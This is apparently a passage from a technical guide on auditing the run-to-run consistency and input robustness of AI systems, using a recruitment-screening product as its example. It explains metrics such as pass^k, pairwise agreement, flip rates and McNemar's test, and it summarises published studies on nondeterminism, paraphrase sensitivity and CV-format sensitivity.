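A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. In a test reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

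All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. The texts then diverged further because each continuation depended on the wording before it.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same numbers every time. When it multiplied a single row alone and then as part of a larger batch, the results for that row differed. With these tests, the lab showed that variation between repeated runs of a language model is mostly not caused by the chip's parallel processors finishing their parts of a sum in a different order each time, as many engineers had thought.

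The company fixed this by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS has since built on the fix in SGLang, its widely used software for running language models. But the recruitment vendor cannot install the fix, because the supplier of the rented model runs the servers.

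An auditor who sends one request at a time to an otherwise idle server may get identical outputs, because the batch size never changes. Employers who use the product when the server is busy may see variation that the auditor missed. Auditors should therefore repeat runs at different hours and on the servers that customers use.

### Measuring agreement

The strictest measure of output consistency is exact match, the share of cases for which every run gives an identical output. It suits scores and yes-or-no decisions but is of little use for text. In the Feynman experiment, for example, no version appeared more than 78 times, so at most 7.7 per cent of all pairs of texts were identical, even though the first difference between them was harmless.

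Exact match also treats four identical runs out of five in the same way as five different answers. Pairwise agreement distinguishes them. The tester sorts the n runs of a case into groups of equivalent outputs, with n₁ outputs in one group, n₂ in another and so on, and calculates the share of pairs in which both outputs belong to the same group:

pairwise agreement = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs agree and one differs, six of the ten pairs match, so the agreement is 0.6. A split of three to two gives 0.4, and five different outputs give 0. Newcomb and Ochoa used this measure in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), where six language models translated 15 software requirements into logical formulas, five times each. They note that it is identical to a term in the statistician Fleiss's method for measuring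 agreement among several human raters.

Fleiss's method also adjusts for agreement by chance, which can be high when one outcome is common. If the recruitment product rejects 90 per cent of applicants, two unrelated decisions would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 0.90 is only 0.08 above chance. The adjusted figure is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by perfect agreement minus the chance agreement. Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

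Someone has to decide which summaries are equivalent. One method is to list the facts that matter for the decision, such as licences, degrees and years of experience, and check each summary against the list. This makes disagreements easy to explain, but it misses differences in tone, such as "some experience" in one summary and "solid experience" in another. Another method is to ask a language model whether everything in summary A follows from summary B, and vice versa. Testers should compare every pair directly, because summary A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C leave a recruiter with different impressions.

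Errors by the judge make a product look less consistent than it is. If a judge wrongly finds a difference in 5 per cent of equivalent pairs, a perfectly consistent product would have a pairwise agreement of 0.95. If those errors are independent, the share of cases in which all ten pairs appear equivalent would fall to about 60 per cent. People have to check a sample of the judge's decisions, including pairs it called equivalent.

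### Success on every run

When the tester knows what counts as success, pass^k gives the probability that a system succeeds on all of k repeated attempts at the same task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several pieces of code, test them and keep one that works. It doesn't suit a hiring product, because a job applicant goes through the product once and cannot choose the best of several results.

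A tester can estimate both from n runs with c successes. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10, because six of the ten possible pairs of runs consist of two successes. Pass@2 is 1, because every pair contains at least one success. The tester then averages each metric over all tasks.

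The difference can be large for current products. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 for 18 models on routine office tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, succeeded on all five runs in 52 per cent of tasks, and most of the others scored below 20 per cent. Toloka, which sells data and testing services for AI, designed the benchmark itself.

Outcome consistency measures how close each task comes to always succeeding or always failing. If p is the success rate on one task, outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0.

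An average success rate is not enough to judge a product's consistency. For example, a product that always succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average as one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task.

| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 90% | over 99.9% |
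| Success on all five runs (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| True outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Average estimate of outcome consistency from five runs | 1.0 | 0.71 |

The vendor of product A can look for what its failures have in common, perhaps two-column CVs, and send those cases to a person. Product B's failures can affect any applicant, so its vendor cannot pick out the risky cases in advance. However, product A fails the same applicants every time, so applying again does not help them.

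The last row of the table is higher for B because five runs are too few to show all of its variation. A task with a true success rate p of 0.9 will succeed on all five runs 59 per cent of the time, which makes it look perfectly consistent. With K runs per task, the estimate is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. For B that is 0.36/5, or about 0.07. A product that decided everything by coin toss would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. A tester can remove the bias by multiplying the estimate by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. For B, (5 × 0.712 − 1)/4 gives 0.64 again.

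Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard that Rabanser and colleagues maintain, explains why they leave the bias in. An earlier version of their formula tried to estimate the underlying variation, but a scaling mistake gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. The researchers replaced it with the present formula and argue that their aim is to describe the runs they observed. That is reasonable for comparing models that all had five runs, but not enough for an auditor who wants to predict results for future applicants or compare a product that had five runs with one that had twenty.

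Outcome consistency has two further weaknesses. It counts only success and failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question scores as perfectly consistent on it. It also depends on accuracy. A product with an average success rate of *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0 at 50 per cent. An auditor can correct for this by rescaling the score so that this minimum becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1. The rescaled score is the intraclass correlation between runs, which is 1 for product A and 0 for product B.

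### The path an agent takes

An agent can reach the same result in different ways, and the difference may matter to an auditor. If a recruitment agent checks the nursing register before inviting one applicant to interview but after inviting another, both may get their interviews, but the second check came too late to prevent a mistaken invitation.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, ignoring the order. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. For example, an agent might open the CV, check the register, score the applicant and send an invitation in one run, but check the register before opening the CV in another. Both runs contain the same actions, so their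 similarity is 1 on the first measure. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in a sequence of four, so their similarity is 0.5 on the second.

Repeated runs also show how much the cost of a task varies. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next may be correct both times and still exceed a customer's budget.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. They also used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and its final changes to a database must match the correct ones. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team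 used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of ordinary users.
- They injected faults, such as time-outs and server errors, into 20 per cent of the agent's calls to outside software.
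- They changed the format of the agent's tools and data without changing the content, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

The robustness score for each change is the accuracy under the new condition divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. After every task, the researchers also asked the agent how confident it was.

Outcome consistency on the dashboard, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, or about 0.44 to 0.84 after the correction for five runs. Agents were fairly consistent in the types of action they took, with similarities of 0.77 to 0.90, but less consistent in the order, at 0.58 to 0.78. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Consistency also varied by benchmark. On Princeton University's *Agent*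 page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency, which combines results, actions and costs, is 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

Half of the agents lost no accuracy from injected faults, and changed formats did little harm to most. Paraphrases did more damage, with robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The drops were larger on GAIA, where the lowest score was 0.66. The researchers suggest that a rephrased airline request still leads to one of a few possible actions, while an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search.

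The good result for faults is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. In Rabanser and colleagues' published procedure, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. With 20 per cent of calls failing at first, an agent would see an error on only about 2 per cent of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The ratio of accuracies also doesn't reflect reversed results, because an agent that fails ten tasks it used to pass under a new format, and passes ten it used to fail, still scores 1.

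Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has clearly improved in newer models, and Claude models did best. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of all tasks could achieve this by stating 80 per cent every time, which would not help anyone decide which results to check. Confidence helps with that decision only if it is higher on the tasks the agent gets right. To measure this, the researchers took pairs of one success and one failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence. It did in 54 to 75 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing. On GAIA, this result has barely improved across models and has declined in some of the newest. A vendor that plans to send only doubtful cases to a human reviewer should therefore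 test whether the product states lower confidence when it is wrong.

The main finding is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. Accuracy across the 15 agents ranged from 17 to 80 per cent, and the combined reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how far reliability lagged behind accuracy, because robustness makes up a third of the combined score and was already close to its maximum for many older models, so the score had less room to rise. The outcome consistency figures are stronger evidence, because even agents that solve four tasks in five give mixed results on some tasks.

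Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they used only one set of supporting software for each. A language model judged whether agents had broken safety rules. The choice and weighting of the measures were partly subjective. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

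The researchers cannot attribute the variation to a single cause. Reasoning models ran at their default settings, GAIA agents used the live web, and the simulated customers in τ-bench could reply differently from one run to the next. The researchers also audited the test software and found faults that affected the results. Agents could reach some of GAIA's answers, and a missing software component made every task with an Excel file fail. Such failures raise the outcome consistency score because the agent fails every time.

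### Retrained predictive systems

Unlike the product's language model, its scoring model gives the same score to the same clean text, because its parameters are fixed after training and it makes no random draws. Rounding differences can occur, but they are far too small to matter unless a score lies almost exactly on the cut-off. If repeated runs give an applicant 71 and then 48, the likely causes are elsewhere in the product, such as a file converter that sometimes times out and passes on half a CV.

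The scores can still be arbitrary because training usually involves chance, for example in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. If the vendor retrained the model on the same past applications, the new model could be just as accurate but reject different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it arises because many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

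The more accurate two such models are, the less they can disagree. If each misjudges 10 per cent of applicants, they can disagree on at most 20 per cent, as in the earlier example of the January and June errors. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 18 per cent.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured the effect in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). One of their datasets, from the news organisation ProPublica, covered Florida defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They found the most accurate simple model for this dataset, then searched for others that were at most 1 percentage point less accurate. One alternative reversed the prediction for more than 17 per cent of the defendants. For 44 per cent, at least one alternative gave a different prediction from the original model.

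The 17 per cent comes from a deliberate search for the model that disagreed most, so ordinary retraining would probably change fewer decisions. An auditor can measure the effect of ordinary retraining by asking the vendor to train the scoring model ten times with different random starting values, then submitting the same applications to all ten versions. If six versions would interview an applicant and four would reject them, the outcome depends on which version the vendor chose. Repeated runs of the version on sale cannot reveal these applicants, because it gives each of them the same answer every time.

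### When outputs may differ

Some variation is desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. An agent that can take several routes to a result may also cope better when one is blocked. For such products, they suggest leaving out the consistency measures that conflict with the product's purpose. Outputs should also change when the facts do. If an applicant's licence expires between two runs, a product that checks the register should report the change.

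The recruitment product should reach the same interview decision each time it runs the same case, although the wording of its summaries may vary. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar case in which an airline's AI agent approves the same refund request three times out of five. Customers in identical circumstances then get different treatment, which may expose the airline to legal claims. They recommend that organisations require a minimum level of consistency before putting an agent into service, and a higher one if nobody reviews its output.

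Borderline cases are harder because a sensible human recruiter might also decide either way. Under Pan and colleagues' definition of reliable reasoning, repeated answers should not contradict one another when the system claims to be certain. A product that scores an applicant at 58 and then 62 gives the recruiter a reason to read the CV if it marks the case as doubtful both times, but not if it presents either score without qualification.

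An agent can also be consistently wrong. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents got only 12.9 per cent of the questions right but tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84, mostly because it failed the same questions repeatedly.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For instance, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. Models whose judgments matched their own output more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes in a collection that physicians had checked, even after the researchers allowed for performance on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, this correlation cannot show that consistency causes mistakes,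 and agreement between writing and judging is not the same as agreement between repeated runs. It is still a good reason not to choose a medical product for its consistency alone, or to rely on a model's approval of its own work.

Some ways of making a product more consistent can also make it repeat its errors more often. A vendor might run the product five times and use the majority decision. If the product is right 90 per cent of the time on a case, the majority will be right 99 per cent of the time, but if it is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 32 per cent.

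A vendor can also store each answer and return it whenever the same application arrives again. Repeated runs will then match perfectly, even if fresh runs would have differed. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the order in which numbers are added can have a similar effect. The product may still assign almost equal probability to crediting a licence and ignoring it, but the same CV now always gets the same result, and an extra space in the file could change that result. An auditor should ask the vendor to switch off stored answers during the test, and should submit slightly altered copies of each application along with identical ones.

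## Controlled changes to the input

A product that always gives the same answer to the same input can still change its answer when the input looks slightly different. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model that picks one answer from a fixed list. The model made the same decision every time it received an identical request. Reversing the order of the answers on the list changed 23 per cent of its decisions in one task. At least 92 per cent of the changed decisions went to whichever answer now came first.

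An auditor can look for such faults by changing an input in a known way and comparing the two outputs. This doesn't require knowing the correct output, only being sure how the change should affect the output.

### Testing without a correct answer

Software engineers developed metamorphic testing for programs whose output is hard to check. For example, someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.3 to ten decimal places, but does know that it equals the sine of π − 1.3. If the program gives clearly different values for the two, at least one is wrong. The rule that connects the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

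An auditor of the recruitment product has the same difficulty, because nobody can say whether an applicant deserves 64 or 71. But if the applicant gets 71 with one layout and 48 with another, the product has made a mistake somewhere. Let x be an application, T(x) the changed application and f the score. An invariance relation requires the score to stay within a tolerance, here three points:

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ 3

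A directional relation requires the score to move a certain way, or at least not the opposite way:

f(T(x)) ≥ f(x)

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied both kinds of test to language software using CheckList, their method and free tool. They used unlabelled tweets to airlines to test products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate text as positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada, should not affect the rating, but it changed Google's rating for 20.8 per cent of tweets, Amazon's for 14.8 per cent and Microsoft's for 7.0 per cent. In a directional test, they added a negative sentence such as "You are lame." Google's rating became noticeably more positive in 34.6 per cent of cases, and Microsoft's in 0.8 per cent.

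Those products date from 2019, so the numbers are out of date, but testers still use the design. CheckList also includes a third type of test, simple cases with known answers, because comparing outputs with each other cannot detect an error that stays the same. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) describes a small language model that was given ten paraphrases of "What is the largest planet?" After Flouro and Chadwick compressed the model, its answers became more consistent, but six of the ten were "the sun".

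### Four relations for the recruitment product

| Change to the application | What the score should do | What the summary should do |
|---|---|---|
| The education section moves above work experience | Stay within three points and on the same side of 60 | Report the same facts |
| A Word file becomes a PDF | Stay within three points and on the same side of 60 | Report the same facts |
| The covering letter gains the sentence "I enjoy birdwatching" | Stay within three points and on the same side of 60 | Report the same job-related facts, with or without the hobby |
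| The CV gains a nursing licence that the advertisement lists as an advantage | Not fall, and normally rise | Report the earlier facts and the licence |

The score needs to meet both conditions in the first three rows. A drop within the tolerance can still cross the cut-off, and a drop from 95 to 65 does not change the decision but suggests a fault that will affect other decisions.

If changing the file format changes the score, the auditor can compare the plain text that the converter produced from each file. A difference between the texts suggests that the converter caused the change. If the texts are identical, the scoring model should have given identical scores, so the auditor should look for a fault between the two components.

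The auditor has to choose the irrelevant sentence separately for each kind of job, because birdwatching is irrelevant for an accountant but relevant for the warden of a nature reserve.

The licence relation has a weak form (the score must not fall) and a strong form (it must rise). A product that gave every applicant a score of 40 would satisfy the weak form and all three invariance relations. The auditor therefore also needs to test the strong form, at least for applicants whose score is below the maximum.

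Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine language models with a relation of this kind. For 186 job advertisements, two models wrote CVs that met the requirements, then versions with qualifications added or removed. Each model under test was asked to choose the better of two candidates but could decline. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83 to 90 per cent of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. When they differed by three, it did so in 98 to 99 per cent. Most of its errors were refusals to choose, which a recruiter can handle more easily than a wrong choice. The nine models' success rate was on average 9 percentage points lower on real CVs from an online forum, so results from artificial CVs are probably too favourable.

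### The draft standard

ISO/IEC 24029-3, the draft standard on neural networks, applies the same approach to many kinds of products. ISO (2025) issued the draft for comment in December 2025. Voting by ISO members closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO still lists the standard as under development, so its requirements may change.

The draft names four properties that a test can examine. Three also appear in the Spanish guide: stability (the output does not change), sensitivity (it changes only within a limit) and reachability (whether an agent's sequence of actions can lead it into particular states). The draft adds relevance, which concerns the parts of the input that influenced the output. For example, a low score caused by a missing licence would be acceptable, but one caused by an unusual font would not. A person has to judge this one input at a time, using tools that estimate each part's influence.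 The draft warns that generalising from such judgements amplifies the person's bias. It also advises against statistical tests of reachability unless the system's range of outputs is small enough, which would seem to rule out such tests for most agents that write free text.

In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, and out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions beyond it. In the draft's example, a speech recogniser is intended for the German spoken in Germany, so background noise and rare loanwords are in-domain and Austrian German is out-of-domain. Use by the expected kinds of users in different proportions also counts as out-of-domain. For example, if the developer expected equal numbers of men and women, use by a group that is 80 per cent men is a change of domain.

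The draft describes two main ways to measure robustness:

- **Performance drop.** The tester measures accuracy, or another suitable metric, under normal and changed conditions. The product passes if the difference is smaller than a threshold.
- **Direct assessment.** The tester states what each output should do after the change and marks each case as a pass or a fail. The product passes if the share of failures is below a threshold.

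For both, the draft requires the tester to set the threshold before the test.

The tester also has to choose what kind of data to use. Paired data contain each case in a normal and a changed form that are otherwise identical. Set-level data consist of two separate collections, which may differ in size and source, such as 400 typed applications from one employer and 150 scans from another. They are easier to collect, but the applicants in the two sets may differ in ways other than the file type, and the tester cannot count changed decisions because no applicant appears twice. A tester can also transform an ordinary collection automatically. A metamorphic test on such data needs no labels, but measuring a drop in performance requires them.

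The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of changes. An applicant may well send a two-column CV as a slightly crooked scan, and a product that handles either problem alone may fail when both occur.

### Changes that cancel out

The two methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Suppose an auditor has 100 applications for which a panel has agreed the correct interview decision, and changes the layout of every CV:

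| | Correct after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before the change** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Wrong before the change** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80 per cent both times, so the performance drop is zero and the product passes. But 20 applicants get a different decision because the layout changed. The flip rate, the share of cases whose decision or correctness changes, is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 13 to 29 per cent.

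McNemar's test shows whether accuracy has changed in paired data like these. It uses only the flips, because a case with the same result both times gives no information about a difference. If the change has no overall effect on accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way. Let b be the number of cases that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. With a correction for small numbers, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the statistic is

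χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Ten flips each way give 1/20, or 0.05, which is no evidence of a change in accuracy. If 15 cases had gone from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the value would be 81/20, or 4.05, which is just enough to conclude that the new layout reduces accuracy.

When there are few flips, the auditor should calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, assuming each flip was equally likely to go either way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method corrects eight errors and introduces one. Nine coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 4 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

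McNemar's test is easy to misuse in a robustness audit because its statistic can be near zero even when the product is unstable, for example when there are forty flips each way. The auditor should report the flip rate, with its interval, alongside the test result. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), a study of whether model judges change their verdicts when the language changes, reports both.

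When a product's outputs vary between identical runs, some flips are not caused by the change to the input. Suppose 6 per cent of summaries no longer mention the applicant's licence after a change of layout. If 5 per cent also stop mentioning it when the auditor resubmits the same file, layout has little effect. A flip rate is hard to interpret without this second figure, which Zhang and colleagues call the re-send rate.

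### Paraphrased questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured flips in 13 language models. It used 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, 989 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 152 harder problems from MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following instructions such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". The 13 models then answered the original questions and the paraphrases with random sampling turned off.

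The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 per cent or more of its words with the original, because it would be too easy. To exclude paraphrases that changed the meaning, they used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the two questions asked for the same thing, and a separate model to check that each followed from the other. Five people then judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

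Average accuracy across the different wordings was mostly within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers compared the grade of each original answer with the most common grade across all wordings of the question. For one model and benchmark, the two grades differed on 23 per cent of questions. They also differed on 23 per cent in another case, even though the model's accuracy was exactly the same by both measures. In up to 47 per cent of the sets of paraphrases, the answers received at least two different grades.

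These maximums come from very small models. GPT-4.1, the best known of the stronger models, received different grades on 3 per cent of GSM8K questions and 14 per cent of SimpleQA questions. Its rate of conflict within sets ranged from 8 to 30 per cent.

Graders could mark answers to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a difference. One small model got about 1 per cent of SimpleQA questions right, but its grades differed on 22 per cent of them, so nearly all of those differences must have been between wrong answers and no answer.

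The share of sets that contain a conflict also depends on how many wordings are in each set. If a model gives a minority answer to 5 per cent of wordings at random, about 37 per cent of sets with nine wordings will contain a conflict. An auditor who uses sets of three wordings should not compare the result with one from sets of nine.

Faulty paraphrases probably account for part of the instability in the better models. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K paraphrases as well, the share of differing grades fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The share hardly changed for the weakest models. The researchers conclude that their findings hold under stricter checks. The overall pattern does hold, but the size of the effect in strong models is uncertain.

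The 13 models are also old. They include OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. OpenAI has since released its GPT-5 and GPT-6 families. Within Qwen 3, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable, so newer systems might do better.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models in April 2026 on logic questions and equivalent versions of them. One kind of rewording turned "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". GPT-5.4 answered both versions correctly for 94 per cent of these questions, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so for 72 per cent. Questions that a model gets wrong both times also lower its score, so the score reflects ability as well as consistency.

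*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable effect of paraphrasing in four recent models. It used dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 of the rewrites passed checks by two judges. The models' average preferences hardly changed but, as with accuracy, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers.

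### CVs and tables

The recruitment product's CVs vary in more than wording. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a test with 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations. Each candidate had five versions of a CV, all based on the same facts. The original used bullet points. The others added redundant phrases, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI writing tool would, or imitated the damage that a file converter can do. Six small open models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared candidates in pairs to see which scored higher. Changing the presentation changed the result in 29 to 46 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. For one model, converter damage changed the most results (47 per cent of comparisons) and redundant phrases the fewest (25 per cent).

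These figures overstate the practical risk in some ways. A change from a tie to a one-point lead counts as a flip, and a fifth of the original pairs consisted of equally qualified candidates, for whom small changes matter most. Chen and Xiao do not report how often the scores changed when a model scored the same CV twice. The models are also much weaker than those a vendor would now rent. The best scored the stronger candidate higher in 78 per cent of pairs. A simple keyword method flipped only 4 per cent of comparisons, but this stability was of little use because the method ranked the stronger candidate higher in just 49 per cent of pairs.

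Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about current models, including GPT-6 Luna. They tested seven models on tables, with tasks such as predicting from someone's past donations whether they will give blood again. They rewrote the requests in 21 ways that kept the content, and checked each rewrite by recovering the original request from it. Writing a row as sentences, a list or another format instead of a bare series of numbers changed 12 to 21 per cent of each model's decisions on rows. Depending on the model, 32 to 43 per cent of decisions flipped under at least one of six changes to the table. Sending the open models the same request again changed only 2 to 9 per cent of their decisions.

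The overall performance score changed much less, by about 7 points at most and by under one point for some models. Most of the flips were in borderline cases, which the models got right about as often as wrong, so the gains and losses tended to cancel out.

Four of the seven models return a probability with each answer, which helped to identify these cases. Among the quarter of row decisions with the highest probabilities, no single rewrite of the table changed more than about 3 per cent for any of the four. When the researchers instead asked ordinary language models to state their confidence, 22 to 27 per cent of the most confident decisions still changed under at least one rewrite. A vendor could use the probabilities to send fragile cases to a recruiter, but should not rely on a model's stated confidence.

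### Images and speech

Tests on images usually add noise, blur or rotation that should not affect the answer. It is also useful to remove information that should affect it. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested models that answer questions about microscope slides of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing the questions caused no detectable change in accuracy for any of four systems, although 8 to 23 per cent of answers changed. The researchers then removed the slide or replaced it with one from another case. This should have reduced accuracy sharply, but the accuracy of one system, SlideChat, hardly changed. Such a system would pass almost any blur test because it makes little use of the image.

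Speech recognition is usually measured by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognition for financial voice assistants with speakers of several British accents. The error rate was 6.0 per cent on clean recordings, 9.8 per cent with echo, 11.8 per cent with background noise, 12.9 per cent over a telephone line and 20.0 per cent when other people's speech overlapped. A combination of problems raised it to 28.6 per cent, which supports the draft standard's requirement for combined tests.

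Average error rates can hide the worst cases. *Back to Basics* (2026) found that as echo increased, the error rate in the worst tenth of recordings rose faster than the average. A customer whose recording falls in that tenth may be unable to use a bank's service at all.

A voice product also has to act correctly on what callers say. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tests whole voice agents with a simulated caller who may have an accent, interrupt, or call over a bad line. The testers change only the caller and give the agent no special settings, so the result applies to the agent customers would use.

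### Whether the change is a fair test

A vendor may dispute a poor result by saying that the auditor changed the meaning of the input, and will sometimes be right. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 relations to three older models in about 550,000 tests. On average, the outputs broke the relation in 18 per cent of tests. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a review of this work, people examined 937 of these violations and found that only about 62 per cent were real faults. If that share held for all the violations, the true failure rate would be about 11 per cent. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, reports false alarm rates from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task.

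The auditor can answer the objection by stating when each change is valid and checking that it was made properly. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, sets rules for shuffling table rows. The tester may not shuffle them if the question mentions the first row or neighbouring records. The contents of every row must stay the same, and the test is invalid if the text "1" has become the number 1. At least 80 per cent of the rows must also move, because a shuffle that left them in place would make the product look robust.

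Automatic checks work less well for prose. Chen and Xiao's software checked whether each CV kept the required facts and gained no new skills, and it accepted 505 of 510 versions. It could not determine whether writing style is relevant to the job. A polished CV may reasonably help an applicant for a press officer job, but should not help an applicant for warehouse work. People who know the job have to judge whether style is relevant before the test, and should also inspect a sample of the pairs in which the product's decision changed.

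Another objection is that the changes are unrealistic. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their tables, 15 to 23 per cent of row decisions changed. A finished product may always write its columns in the same order, in which case its users would never see these changes. The result still matters because it means that decisions about some people depend on a programmer's arbitrary choice of column order, much as they can depend on the random starting values in training.

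To estimate how many people a fault affects, the auditor needs to know how common the change is. If a two-column layout flips 20 per cent of decisions and 5 per cent of applicants use one, about 1 applicant in 100 gets a different decision because of it. The draft standard suggests starting both from a description of the intended use and from problems that users have met. For the recruitment product, that would mean collecting the layouts and file types that applicants send. Using results from other settings is risky, since *Back to Basics* found that robustness in one language or recording setting can be a poor guide to robustness in another.

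Finally, a vendor can tune a product to a known test, and the benefit may be limited. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, the speech models with extra training narrowed the gap on telephone speech, the kind of audio used in that training. Training a product on two-column CVs is acceptable if it then handles all such CVs, but not if it handles only the template in the published test.

Comparing results on original and changed inputs can help to detect such tuning, but the evidence is often ambiguous. Faghih and colleagues found that all 13 models were less accurate on average on paraphrased GSM8K problems than on the published wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Seeing the published problems in training would explain this gap, but so could faulty paraphrases. The researchers also point out that models often failed on the original problem and succeeded on a paraphrase, which memorisation cannot explain.

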